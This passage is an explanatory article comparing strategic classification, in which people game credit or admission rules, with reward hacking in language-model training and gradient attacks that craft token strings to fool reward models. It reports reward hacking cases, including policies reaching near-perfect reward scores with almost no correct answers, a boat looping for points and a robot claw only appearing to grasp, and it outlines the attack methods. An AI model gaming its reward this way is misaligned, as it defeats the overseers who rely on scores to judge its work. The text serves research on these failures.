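# Cost-Bounded Gaming and Gradient-Found Exploits: How Well Best-Response Models Predict What Trained AI Policies Do

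## What is being compared when a classifier is gamed and a reward model is fooled?

Strategic classification is the study of what happens to a learned decision rule when the people it judges know about it and can change its inputs. Something similar happens in AI training, where it is called reward hacking: a model raises the score used as its training signal without getting better at the task the score is meant to measure. Writers on both subjects invoke Goodhart's law. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

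A bank's credit model scores loan applicants partly on how many credit accounts they hold. An applicant who knows this opens two more before applying, which raises her score without changing her ability to repay. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, uses this as a standard case.

The other case comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's language models used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors increasingly often. Staff traced the habit to a reward signal they had designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, that signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. Training made high-scoring answers more likely, so the models mentioned goblins more often even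 though nobody had asked for them.

Gaming a classifier and fooling a reward model both raise a score for a reason its designers did not intend. An applicant who games a classifier weighs the gain against the effort and expense, but it is much less clear that anything in a language model's training corresponds to that weighing.

### Scorers and policies

A scorer is any learned model whose output somebody, or some procedure, is raising. The bank's credit model is one.

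A reward model is a scorer that has learned from judgments of quality and gives a response a number, which then serves as the training signal for another model. For instance, annotators mark the better of two chatbot answers, and the reward model learns to give the marked answer the higher number. In the most common version, as Lambert sets it out, training fits the formula

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(R(y_1) - R(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

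where $R$ is the score and $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability. A lead of two points corresponds to a probability of about 88% that the annotator prefers the first answer. Only differences count, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 7 means nothing by itself.

A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning, and these scores must then be combined into one score for the whole solution. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) worked with two families of these models, using the last step's score for the Skywork models and the lowest step score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 gets 0.8 under the Skywork rule and 0.2 under the Qwen rule.

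The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Asked for the capital of France, a policy might answer "Paris" with probability 0.95 and something longer the rest of the time. In reinforcement learning from a score, the policy repeatedly produces responses, the scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make highly rated responses more probable. Each sampled response is a rollout, so sixteen attempts at one algebra problem are sixteen rollouts.

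A boat-racing game called CoastRunners gives the best-known example of where this can lead. As Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, retell it, researchers trained an agent on the game's own points and got a boat that circled a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players and never needed to finish the race. (The points there came from a fixed formula. With a learned scorer there is the further trouble that the scorer itself may be wrong.)

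True quality is what the designers wanted the scorer to measure, such as whether a credit applicant will repay. Experimenters can rarely measure it directly, so they use stand-ins. Tiwari and colleagues checked answers against the known solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. Real human judges are also only a stand-in. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched video clips of a robot claw and chose the clip that looked closer to success. The trained claw hovered between the camera and the object and only appeared to hold it.

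An input is off-distribution when it is unlike the examples in the scorer's training data. For a reward model trained on ordinary chatbot answers, one rare word repeated for a page is off-distribution. The model still outputs a score, but little in its training ties that score to quality. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how a policy can exploit the regions where the reward model is inaccurate, a problem that is worse when preference data are scarce.

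### Gaming

Gaming is a rise in score without an equal rise in true quality. The invented figures below put score and quality on the same scale.

| Case | Change in score | Change in true quality | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | +5 | improvement |
| B | +5 | 0 | gaming |
| C | +5 | +2 | improvement of 2, gaming of 3 |
| D | +5 | −3 | gaming, with damage |

Telling these cases apart requires measuring both score and quality. All four cases are equally successful by score, and by quality alone case B is indistinguishable from a training run in which nothing happened. In the goblin episode, OpenAI established that the reward signal favoured creature words but published no measure of whether the answers containing them were better or worse. The episode is therefore evidence that a policy drifts toward what scores well, but it only suggests gaming.

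Tiwari and colleagues report both. They trained a small language model on AIME problems using only a Skywork process reward model's scores as the reward. The score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 3 to 4%. The Skywork model estimates the probability that a solution will succeed. Taken at face value, its scores gave a better than 80% chance of success to solutions that were correct at most 4% of the time, which is roughly case B.

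The two columns are rarely this close to comparable. An ordinary reward model's scores have no natural unit, so it may be impossible to say whether a gain of two points matches a gain of four percentage points in accuracy. This makes case C hard to establish outside an invented table. Experiments are most convincing where quality stays flat or falls, because no conversion is needed.

Other papers often define reward hacking more strictly. *RubricArmor* (2026) follows an older definition, under which reward hacking occurs when raising the proxy lowers the true objective, so only case D qualifies. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also counts behaviour that bypasses the objective, so it includes case B too. Overfitting is a different problem. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. In reward hacking, as Lambert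 explains, the policy does get better at earning the score, but the score does not quite match the true objective.

The literature on human applicants instead distinguishes gaming from improvement by the means a person uses. In Podimata's survey, some features are causal, meaning that changing them changes the underlying fact, and others are only proxies. Studying more to pass an admission threshold makes a student a better candidate, while switching schools to get a better class rank does not, though the motive may be the same. The two definitions usually agree, but only the definition by outcome carries over easily to a language model, where it is often hard to say what the "features" are, let alone which of them are causal.

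### Who or what is searching

Gaming needs something that searches for a higher score, and the two literatures have different searchers in mind. There are three to keep apart.

The best-responding agent is a person or firm that has something to gain from a decision and can change its own features, the entries in its file. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that the number of books in a household predicts a child's success at school. If a school used that number for admissions, parents could buy books that nobody reads. Changing features from x to x' has a manipulation cost, c(x, x'), which holds the agent back. In some versions of the theory this cost grows with the distance between x and x', and others use a graph that lists the possible changes.

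The standard model assumes that the agent knows the rule and its own costs, and picks the change with the largest gain after costs, called its best response. Podimata calls full knowledge a useful worst-case assumption that is far from the truth in practice, and finds that no model of partial knowledge has become standard. Lenders often keep their rules secret for fear of gaming, but Hardt and colleagues argue that information leaks and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions.

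A gradient attack starts from an input, computes how to change each adjustable part to raise the scorer's output, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats. The experimenter decides which parts it can change. Tiwari and colleagues took flawed solutions to AIME problems and used the attack to choose up to 100 extra tokens (words or pieces of words). In one variant, it chose a point in the numerical space the scorer uses to represent words, and that point did not have to match any actual word. The attack is limited by the number of tokens and the computing time, but it isn't penalised for departing from ordinary language unless the experimenter adds a term for this to the objective. It requires access to the scorer's internals, which Tiwari and colleagues class as white-box access. The attack produces a doctored input without changing any model's behaviour.

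A policy trained by reinforcement learning differs on each of these points. Training changes the policy's parameters, and with them the probabilities of many responses at once. The search can use only responses that the policy samples. Training often includes a KL penalty, with weight β, that grows as the policy's response probabilities move away from those of the reference policy, the model from which training started. This penalty somewhat resembles a manipulation cost, but engineers choose it and can leave it out. Lambert reports that many setups for training reasoning models now switch it off entirely. The only information training needs about the scorer is the scores it gives to rollouts, which Tiwari and colleagues class as black-box access.

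Because a policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, rewarding a behaviour on some prompts can also change what it does on others. Loan applications don't have this effect, since one applicant's extra accounts don't change her neighbour's file. OpenAI applied its goblin-friendly reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt.

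### Two gradients

Gradient attacks and policy training both follow gradients, and it is easy to assume that they therefore do much the same thing. The gradients are of different quantities. For a prompt $q$ and a response $y$, an attack on the response uses

$$\nabla_y R(q, y),$$

the rate at which the score changes as the response itself changes. To compute it one must differentiate through the scorer, and so one needs its weights.

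Policy training tries to raise the average score of the policy's responses. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid q)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$. The average is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid q)\, R(q, y).$$

Now differentiate with respect to $\theta$. The score of a given response does not depend on the policy's parameters, so the derivative falls entirely on $\pi_\theta$. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$,

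$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(q, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q) \big].$$

This is the policy gradient, in a simplified form of the derivation that Lambert gives. It uses $R$ only as a multiplier and contains no derivative of $R$. The algorithm estimates the expectation from a batch of rollouts and usually subtracts a baseline, such as the batch average, from each reward. If a batch has two rollouts, scoring 1 and 3, the baseline is 2, and the update makes the first less probable and the second more probable. The procedure would run unchanged if a panel of people supplied the scores instead of a reward model.

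A gradient attack can move directly toward an input that no language model would plausibly write, including the gibberish that some reward models score highly. Policy training has no gradient pointing to such inputs, because a response that never appears among the rollouts contributes nothing to the policy gradient estimate, however high its score would have been.

### What a forecast can get wrong

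A best-response analysis treats a trained policy like an applicant gaming a classifier. To forecast what the policy will do, the analyst writes down what each response would score, assigns a penalty for departing from ordinary responses, and computes which departure has the highest score after the penalty. The question is whether such forecasts underestimate or overestimate how much trained policies game the reward model.

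"Less" and "more" can refer to the size of the gap between the rise in score and the rise in true quality. A forecast understates the gap if it turns out wider than predicted, and overstates it if narrower.

They can also refer to direction, meaning the features or tricks that raise the score. A forecast underpredicts if the policy uses a trick that was not on the analyst's list, and overpredicts if the list contains tricks the policy never uses. Direction can depend heavily on the scorer. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy against the Skywork model, the policy produced elaborate, faulty working. When they trained the same starting policy against the Qwen model, it ended up announcing that it would solve the problem step by step and then stopping.

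A forecast can also understate gaming by predicting that it will begin later in training than it does. The standard best-response model is hard to assess on timing because it doesn't include training time. The agent observes the rule and responds in a single move. In a training run, quality often improves for a while before it declines, so a forecast that is right about the end of the run may not help in deciding when to stop it.

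A prediction about a single run can be right about one of the three and wrong about the others. Suppose an analyst had predicted that the policy trained against the Qwen model would reach a near-perfect score with no correct answers, by padding its solutions with confident mathematical phrases, after about a thousand training steps. The score reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, so the analyst would have been right about the size. The analyst would have been wrong about the trick and also about the timing, because the score reached its maximum within the first hundred steps, ten times sooner than predicted.

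## How does strategic classification predict an agent's response?

Hardt and colleagues treat classification as a game between a designer and an agent, played in a fixed order.

1. The designer publishes a classifier f, which gives every possible set of features either a 1 (accept) or a 0 (reject).
2. An agent with features x sees f and picks the features x' that maximize f(x') − c(x, x').
3. The designer applies f to x'.

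Staying put costs nothing, so an agent whom f already accepts has no reason to move. An agent whom f rejects looks for the cheapest x' that f would accept and goes there if it costs less than acceptance is worth. Otherwise she stays where she is, because a partial move would cost something and still leave her rejected. (Hardt and colleagues score rejection as −1, which makes acceptance worth 2 in their version, but the reasoning is the same.)

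The designer knows all this before publishing f. He picks the f that makes f(x') match h(x), the correct decision about the agent before she moved, for the largest share of agents.

### A loan with a cutoff

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants and lends to those who score 10 or above. This is the right cutoff because applicants who start at or above 10 repay and those who start below it don't. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising their score by one point costs 0.5. No applicant will raise their score by more than two points, because doing so would cost more than the loan is worth.

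An applicant at 8.5 is 1.5 short of 10. Moving to exactly 10 costs her 0.75 and gets her a loan worth 1, so she moves and gains 0.25. An applicant at 7.5 is 2.5 short and would have to pay 1.25 for the same loan, so he doesn't move. An applicant at 11 does nothing. The bank therefore lends to everyone who started above 8, including the people between 8 and 10 who won't repay.

The bank can respond by raising the boundary from 10 to 12. The applicant at 8.5 is now 3.5 short and gives up, while one who started at 10.5 pays 0.75 to reach 12. Everyone who started above 10 gets a loan and nobody who started below 10 does, so the bank's decisions are right again. But good applicants between 10 and 12 now have to pay to raise their scores, which they wouldn't need to do if nobody gamed the score. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*,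 study this cost to deserving applicants, known as "social burden". They prove that, within a broad class of assumptions about how people behave, a designer who assumes perfect best responses imposes the largest social burden.

The bank's repair also works only if every applicant can move equally far. Suppose half of them have a cost of only 0.25 a unit and can therefore move 4 units. No boundary then classifies everyone correctly. With the boundary at 12, members of this half who started between 8 and 10 get loans they won't repay. Raising it to 14 shuts them out, but it also shuts out applicants who started between 10 and 12 and have a cost of 0.5 a unit.

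For a scorer with a cutoff, the model predicts that only agents slightly below the cutoff will move, that they will move no further than the value of acceptance justifies, and that they will stop as soon as they pass.

With one score and one cutoff the designer's calculation is easy. With many features it can be very hard, and how hard depends on the cost. Hardt and colleagues get their best results for costs they call separable, which in the simplest case have the form

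$$c(x, x') = \max\big(0,\; g(x') - g(x)\big),$$

where g(x) is the price of having features x. A household with 50 books that wants 100 pays for 50 more, and getting rid of books is free. Now take any classifier, however complicated, and suppose that the cheapest features it accepts have a price of 30. If acceptance is worth 1, an agent gets in exactly when her own features are already worth more than 29. Agents sort themselves by g alone, and all the designer really chooses is where on g the line falls. Hardt and colleagues can therefore give an efficient learning algorithm even where the correct classifier h is itself computationally hard to learn. For general costs, including ones that behave like ordinary distances, they show that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it in reasonable time on every case.

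### Balls, graphs and several features

Other versions of the theory limit movement without assigning it a cost. Chen, Liu and Podimata let an agent move freely within a ball of fixed radius around x, but not outside it. With a radius of 2, the same applicants get loans from the bank as before. If the loan becomes worth 3, however, an applicant whose cost is 0.5 a unit will move up to 6 units, whereas an applicant in a ball of radius 2 still moves at most 2. The ball also doesn't determine where an agent stops. Every accepted point inside it is equally good for her, so predicting that she stops at the decision boundary requires a further assumption, such as that she moves to the nearest accepted point.

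In a graph, each possible set of features is a node and each permitted change is an arrow. An applicant with two credit accounts may have an arrow to "three accounts" but none to "ten more years at the same address". Arrows can run one way only, and a single arrow can lead to a very different set of features, so moves needn't be small. Both limits fit into the original formula, with a cost of zero for allowed moves and a prohibitive cost for the rest. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) combines a cost for movement with a budget that agents can't exceed.

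When a score adds up several features, the shape of the cost function determines which of them an agent changes. Suppose a score is 0.7 times feature A plus 0.3 times feature B, and an applicant is one point short. Raising A by one unit costs 7, and raising B by one unit costs 1. If these unit costs stay constant, each unit of cost adds 0.1 points to her score through A or 0.3 through B, so she changes only B. She needs to raise B by 3.33 units, at a cost of 3.33, whereas using A alone would cost 10.

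Suppose instead that the cost of changing a feature grows with the square of the change, with weights of 7 and 1 on the squares. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that the best response then changes every feature, each in proportion to its weight in the score divided by its weight in the cost. The same applicant moves A by 0.625 and B by 1.875. An analyst who used the right weights but assumed that cost grows linearly would wrongly expect the applicant to change only one feature.

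### When the same move is improvement

The designer in Hardt and colleagues' game compares f(x') with h(x), the correct decision on the agent's *original* features. Every unqualified agent that is accepted after changing its features therefore counts as a mistake. This is right when the agent buys books and leaves them unread in an attic, but wrong when the agent is a student who becomes qualified by studying.

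Ebrahimi and colleagues mention college admissions, where a student can raise a grade by studying or by cheating. A model that contains only the grade represents both the same way. Only studying is improvement, because it produces the knowledge that the college wants the grade to measure.

The distinction doesn't change the prediction of what the agent will do, but it can reverse the advice to the designer. Suppose the bank's score measures savings, and savings cause people to repay. The applicant who moves from 8.5 to 10 then becomes a good borrower. If the bank raises the boundary to 12 to stop her, she stays at 8.5 and the bank loses a good customer.

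A designer could respond by using only features that cause the outcome. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) describe this as an extreme form of economists' common habit of keeping the predictors that theory supports and dropping the rest. They think this habit amounts to assuming that the included features are impossible to manipulate and the excluded ones can be manipulated at no cost, when most behavior can be manipulated at some cost. Their own model leaves out causal features, so it would not cover the student who studies, though they think it could be extended to do so.

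Manipulation can also help a designer when it doesn't change the outcome being predicted. If careful people are both more likely to repay and more willing to take the trouble of opening the right accounts, the bank can use the extra accounts to identify them. Opening the accounts is still gaming, because it raises an applicant's score without changing her ability to repay, but it improves the bank's decisions. Björkegren and colleagues trace the idea to Michael Spence's work on signaling in economics.

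### The missing pile-up

In the loan example, everyone who starts between 8 and 10 moves to exactly 10, so the scores after the response should have an empty band just below the boundary and a pile of applicants right on it. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if agents best-respond perfectly to an accept-or-reject rule, the resulting distribution of features either is the original one, because nobody moved, or has a jump in it. The jump remains even if costs differ between agents or agents respond only approximately well.

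They then look for such jumps in existing data. In 2003, US lenders commonly required a credit score of at least 620, on a scale of 300 to 850, for prime-rate loans, but the distribution of scores appears continuous. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives restaurants just under a rounding point a reason to post fake reviews, but an earlier study found no significant jump at those points. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that lenders may use other information and different cutoffs, which weakens the credit evidence a little.

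The third case is the most informative. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did once show jumps at the passing marks, because the teachers who graded the exams deliberately raised scores that fell just short. When reforms in 2012 largely took away that power, the jumps disappeared, even though students had as much reason to pass as before. The teachers knew the passing mark and could set a score exactly, so perfect best response described their behavior well. It failed for the students, who could only try harder.

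Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a noisy response model, in which each agent best-responds to the true classifier plus a small random error of her own. In the loan example, an applicant at 8.5 who believes the boundary is 9.7 moves 1.2 units at a cost of 0.6 and doesn't get the loan. Another at 8.5 who believes it is 10.6 thinks she is 2.1 short and doesn't try, though reaching the true boundary would have cost her less than the loan is worth. One at 7.5 who believes it is 9.4 spends 0.95 and is also refused. Across many applicants, these errors spread the cluster at the boundary into a smooth distribution. As in the standard model, no agent spends more than a loan is worth, and the noisy model approaches the standard one as the errors shrink to zero. A bank that plans for noisy applicants raises its boundary by less than one that assumes applicants know the boundary exactly.

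Noise in agents' responses also affects whether retraining has a stable point. A designer who keeps refitting a classifier to the latest data may hope to reach one that is optimal for the behavior it induces, so that refitting no longer changes it. If agents best-respond perfectly, no such classifier exists once any positive fraction of them, chosen at random, doesn't respond strategically. Stable classifiers do exist when responses are noisy, whether or not some agents ignore the rule.

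### A survey on dividing up effort

In the noisy response model, people's mistakes are random. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether they are biased in a particular direction. In September 2024 they recruited 100 people on the survey platform Prolific and asked each to advise a family member on a college application that an AI system would assess. Participants divided ten hours among the parts of the application. Each of the first four hours spent on a part added 5 points to it, each of the next four added 2.5, and each hour after that added 1. A bar chart accurately showed each part's weight. Some participants saw two parts, a resume and a cover letter, while others also saw an interview and a LinkedIn profile. The weights were either similar or very unequal.

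| Parts and weights | Best answer | Everything on one part | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, similar | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Four, similar | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Two, unequal | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Four, unequal | 1 | 1 | 22 |

With similar weights, 35 of 52 people found a best answer, compared with 6 of 48 with unequal weights. Part of that drop comes from the task itself. In the two-part version, similar weights allow three correct whole-hour answers, because any division that puts no more than six hours on either part is optimal. Unequal weights allow only one, eight hours and two. But people also erred in a consistent direction. They put too little time into the part that counted most, by an average of 2.13 hours with two parts and 4.11 hours with four, and too much into the part that counted least. In the four-part version with unequal weights, 18 people spent time on the LinkedIn profile, where any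 time was wasted.

Ebrahimi and colleagues explain most of this with a curve from the psychology of risk, under which people overrate small weights and underrate large ones. The curve doesn't explain why, when the weights were similar, the people who made mistakes all favored the resume, which had started with a lower score than the cover letter. The participants were advising on an imaginary application with no cutoff to reach, so the survey tests how people divide their effort but not whether they stop once they have done enough.

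Such biases can hurt the designer too. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' model, qualified applicants can also misjudge the rule and fall short of the boundary. If enough of them do, the designer would have been better off with applicants who were more skilled at gaming the rule.

### Measuring the cost in Kenya

Neither old score distributions nor a survey shows what a move costs anybody. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured it in a field experiment. With the Busara Center in Nairobi they put an app on the phones of 1,557 people. The app recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to what it recorded, in imitation of the Kenyan lending apps that base credit on such data. (Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making actual loans.)

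The payment had no cutoff. It rose steadily with behavior, by an amount β for each extra text or call, while the cost of changing a behavior from x to x' grew with the square of the change:

$$\text{gain} = \beta\,(x' - x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,(x' - x)^2, \qquad \text{largest when} \quad x' - x = \frac{\beta}{c}.$$

A person sends texts until the next one is more trouble than it is worth. To find c, the researchers randomly assigned people weekly offers on single behaviors, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. They estimated c at 0.035 for sending texts, so an offer of one cent a text should produce about 29 extra texts a week. For making calls, they estimated it at 0.48, so one cent a call should produce about two extra calls a week.

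The offers clearly changed what people did. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly as the number of people called during working hours. Responses grew roughly in proportion to the size of the offer, as a squared cost implies, although people reacted less to penalties than to rewards. Paying for missed incoming calls also led people to send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call them. Most such side effects were estimated too imprecisely to use, so the researchers set them to zero. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as people at the 10th.

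The experiment then tested the full forecast. The app offered, for instance, up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed from someone's phone use that she was a high earner. Some people faced an ordinary rule, fitted with LASSO, a standard regression method, as though behavior would not change. Others faced a "strategy-robust" rule, which the researchers fitted to anticipate the best responses implied by the costs they had measured. Some people saw the formula and had a calculator to try it out, and others saw only the offer.

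When people couldn't see the formula, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behavior went in the direction that raised their payment. When they could see it, 75.4% did, though most of the individual estimates were too noisy to be statistically significant. Showing people the ordinary rule raised its typical error, the gap between what the app paid and what the researchers wanted it to pay, by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. The strategy-robust rule, when shown, had an error of $4.13, 9.3% above the $3.78 baseline. The difference between the two rules is statistically significant when all the targets are pooled (p = 0.021), but for the income target alone it could easily be chance (p = 0.495).

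The best-response model was useful for designing a rule, but it forecast the damage from gaming well for one rule and poorly for the other. For the strategy-robust rule it predicted an error of $4.02, close to the observed $4.13. For the ordinary rule it predicted $7.78, an increase of $4.12 over the error with no manipulation. The observed increase was $0.86, about a fifth of that. The standard errors on the predicted $7.78 and the observed $4.64 are only around 20 cents, so week-to-week noise can't account for the gap. Björkegren and colleagues accept that their model ranks rules well but is less accurate about how badly the more manipulable ones will do.

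The forecast also depended on differences between people. When the researchers removed the unexplained part of gaming ability from the model, it predicted the rules' errors no better than assuming nobody would change anything. As the loan example shows, the designer can subtract the distance people move if it is the same for everybody, so the lasting harm comes from not knowing how far each person moved.

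### What the forecast takes as given

Hardt and colleagues assume that the designer already knows the manipulation cost. In Kenya, these costs had to be estimated, and signing people up and running the offers on single behaviors took 19 weeks. The full list of estimates, in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), runs from 0.03 for sending a text to about 184 billion for each percentage point of time spent near the Busara office. The second figure is best read as no detectable response. Asking people to guess the costs would be cheaper, but the guesses of 171 respondents had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured values.

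In the model, the agent also finds the exact optimum. A formula gives that optimum when the boundary is straight, but an agent facing a neural network would have to search for it. Even with a bar chart and at most four numbers to choose, most of the Prolific participants who were given unequal weights missed the optimum.

Strategic classification treats the list of features, and the ways to change them, as fixed. Björkegren and colleagues recognized that people might in time find new and easier ways to manipulate a behavior, so they used focus groups to collect the most effective methods and discussed them with every participant at the start. Their cost estimates therefore account for these methods, but not for any that the focus groups missed. Discovering one of those could suddenly make a feature much easier to manipulate than estimated.

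Finally, the agent in the model moves only once, while real gaming can take much longer. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report of a swindler who spent several months working out a lender's algorithm with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished. The model also requires the designer to commit to a rule in advance. In a simulation with three features, Björkegren and colleagues instead had the designer refit an ordinary rule each time agents responded to the last one. The rule never settled, and its squared error swung between roughly 4,200 and 1,490 in the early rounds, though it always looked accurate on the data that had just come in. A rule chosen once, in anticipation of the response, had an error of 6.86.

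## How does gradient search find inputs that fool a learned model?

An attacker and a best-responding agent both have to search when the model is a neural network with thousands of inputs, and they usually follow the gradient. They change each input slightly in the direction that raises the score, then recompute the gradient, because it will have changed.

Suppose a model scores two inputs with $R(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 - x_1^2 + 2x_2$, and an attacker starts at (0, 0), where the score is 0 and the gradient is (3, 2). Adding one tenth of the gradient moves the inputs to (0.3, 0.2) and raises the score to 1.21. The gradient there is (2.4, 2), because increasing $x_1$ adds less to the score as $x_1$ grows, and the next step leads to (0.54, 0.4) and a score of 2.13. If the rules forbid moving any input more than 0.5 from its starting value, the attacker sets $x_1$ back to 0.5 and continues.

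Researchers call this procedure projected gradient descent (PGD), or ascent when the aim is to raise a quantity. It is "projected" because it moves any point that leaves the permitted region back to the region's edge. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vorobeychik, 2023) describes PGD as a common heuristic for continuous inputs. Against a neural network, PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest score in the region, because it may stop at any point from which small steps no longer help.

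### Searching over words

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. But language models represent each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and an attacker can adjust those numbers directly. Vorobeychik sees this as an advantage because the search becomes continuous and because distance between embeddings tracks meaning better than the number of altered words does. He concedes that this approach still doesn't preserve the meaning of a whole sentence.

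Because the numbers found this way usually match no real token, Tiwari and colleagues also ran a version that ends in real tokens. At each position the attack keeps a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities can change smoothly. The attack then maximizes

$$\text{average score} - \lambda\,\Omega, \qquad \Omega = -\sum_{i}\sum_{v} p_{i,v}\log p_{i,v},$$

where $p_{i,v}$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$. The penalty Ω is the entropy, which measures how undecided each position is. A position split evenly between two tokens adds 0.69 to it, a 90–10 split adds 0.33, and a single certain token adds nothing. By raising λ during the search, the researchers let the attack wander among mixtures early on and then forced each position to settle on one token. Against the smaller Skywork reward model, the resulting strings still drove the scores of flawed solutions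 close to the maximum.

### Many small changes

In the early 2010s, researchers discovered that image classifiers confidently mislabel some pictures that look identical to ones they label correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that even a plain weighted sum has this weakness if it has enough inputs, whereas others had suspected that deep networks were vulnerable because they were too irregular.

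Suppose the score is $w^\top x$, the sum of each input times its weight. Adding a change η to the inputs changes the score by $w^\top \eta$. If no input may move by more than ε, the score rises most when each input moves by exactly ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative. With $n$ inputs and weights of average absolute value $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, so for fixed ε and $m$ the rise is proportional to the number of inputs.

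Suppose a scorer has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01, and an attacker moves each input by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score. Each move adds 0.0005, for a total of 5. If the attacker instead chose each direction by tossing a coin, the moves would mostly cancel, and the typical change in score would be $0.0005 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.05$, a hundredth as much. A tester who tried only random changes would think the scorer very stable.

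An experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues supports this. For a neural network, they used the sign of the gradient in place of the sign of each weight and altered the input in a single step, which they called the fast gradient sign method. A network that read handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the digits altered this way. Adding random noise to the training digits hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Training on digits altered by the attack itself reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

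The arithmetic is certain for a weighted sum, but researchers dispute whether it explains what happens in a neural network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves like a weighted sum all the way from a picture to its altered version. It reported that the network's response instead bends, and does so more often along the attack's direction than along a random one. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes a rival account, in which classifiers rely on features that do predict the label but that small changes can destroy. The attack succeeds whichever explanation is right, so the dispute matters more for how to repair scorers than for whether they are vulnerable.

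### What counts as cheap

The attack on 10,000 inputs is tiny if measured by the largest change to any single input. But if altering an input costs 0.01, however small the change, and each point of score is worth 1, the attack costs 100 and gains 5. Altering fewer inputs doesn't help, because each alteration still costs 0.01 and adds only 0.0005 to the score, so a best-responding agent wouldn't alter any of them.

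Under that charge, the agent would do better to alter one input a great deal. Raising a single input by 500 also adds 5 points, and it costs 0.01. A limit of 0.05 per input rules that out by a factor of 10,000. (A pixel with values between 0 and 1 can't rise by 500. Taking one all the way from 0 to 1 would add 0.01 to the score, exactly what it costs, so here the agent would leave the picture alone.)

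An attack can therefore fall within a distance limit but have a high manipulation cost, or the reverse. Which measure to use depends on what makes an attack hard for the searcher. A program can alter every pixel in an image almost as easily as one, whereas a person would find it much harder to change 10,000 habits than one.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) argue in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* that distance between inputs is often meaningless for the kind of table a bank or fraud detector uses. In their example, a fraudster's transaction lists an amount of $200 and an Android phone. It makes little sense to ask whether switching to an iPhone is "imperceptible", or whether it is a bigger change than raising the amount to $201, but the fraudster can say what each change would cost.

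### Leaving the training data

Suppose a scorer is trained on examples in which two features are always equal, and that true quality is the sum of the two. An example with both features at 1 has a quality of 2. A scorer with weights of 1 and 1 fits every training example perfectly, but so does one with weights of 5 and −3, since 5 − 3 is also 2.

A gradient attack on the scorer with weights 5 and −3 starts at (1, 1) and moves in the direction (5, −3). One full step leads to (6, −2). The score there is 36, up from 2, while true quality has gone from 2 to 4. The steepest way up separates two features that always went together in the data, so the very first step leaves the training distribution. Training could have corrected the weights only if it had included an example where the features differed. (Many training methods favor small weights and would have found 1 and 1 here. With a large network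 it is much harder to know which of the many functions that fit the data training has produced.)

A steep slope may reflect real quality or an error in the scorer, and the gradient is the same either way. Training makes large errors less likely near the training data, but not further away. Once a search that always takes the steepest path leaves that region, it will tend to raise the score by exploiting errors. Goodfellow and colleagues compare classifiers that can be fooled this way to a "Potemkin village", a front that convinces visitors only while they stay on the expected route.

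Training on attacked inputs corrects some of the model's errors on them. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that deep networks, unlike weighted sums, can represent a function that resists these attacks, but ordinary training doesn't require them to learn one. Even after retraining, their network had an average confidence of 81.4% on the attacked digits it misclassified.

### The attacker as an agent with preferences

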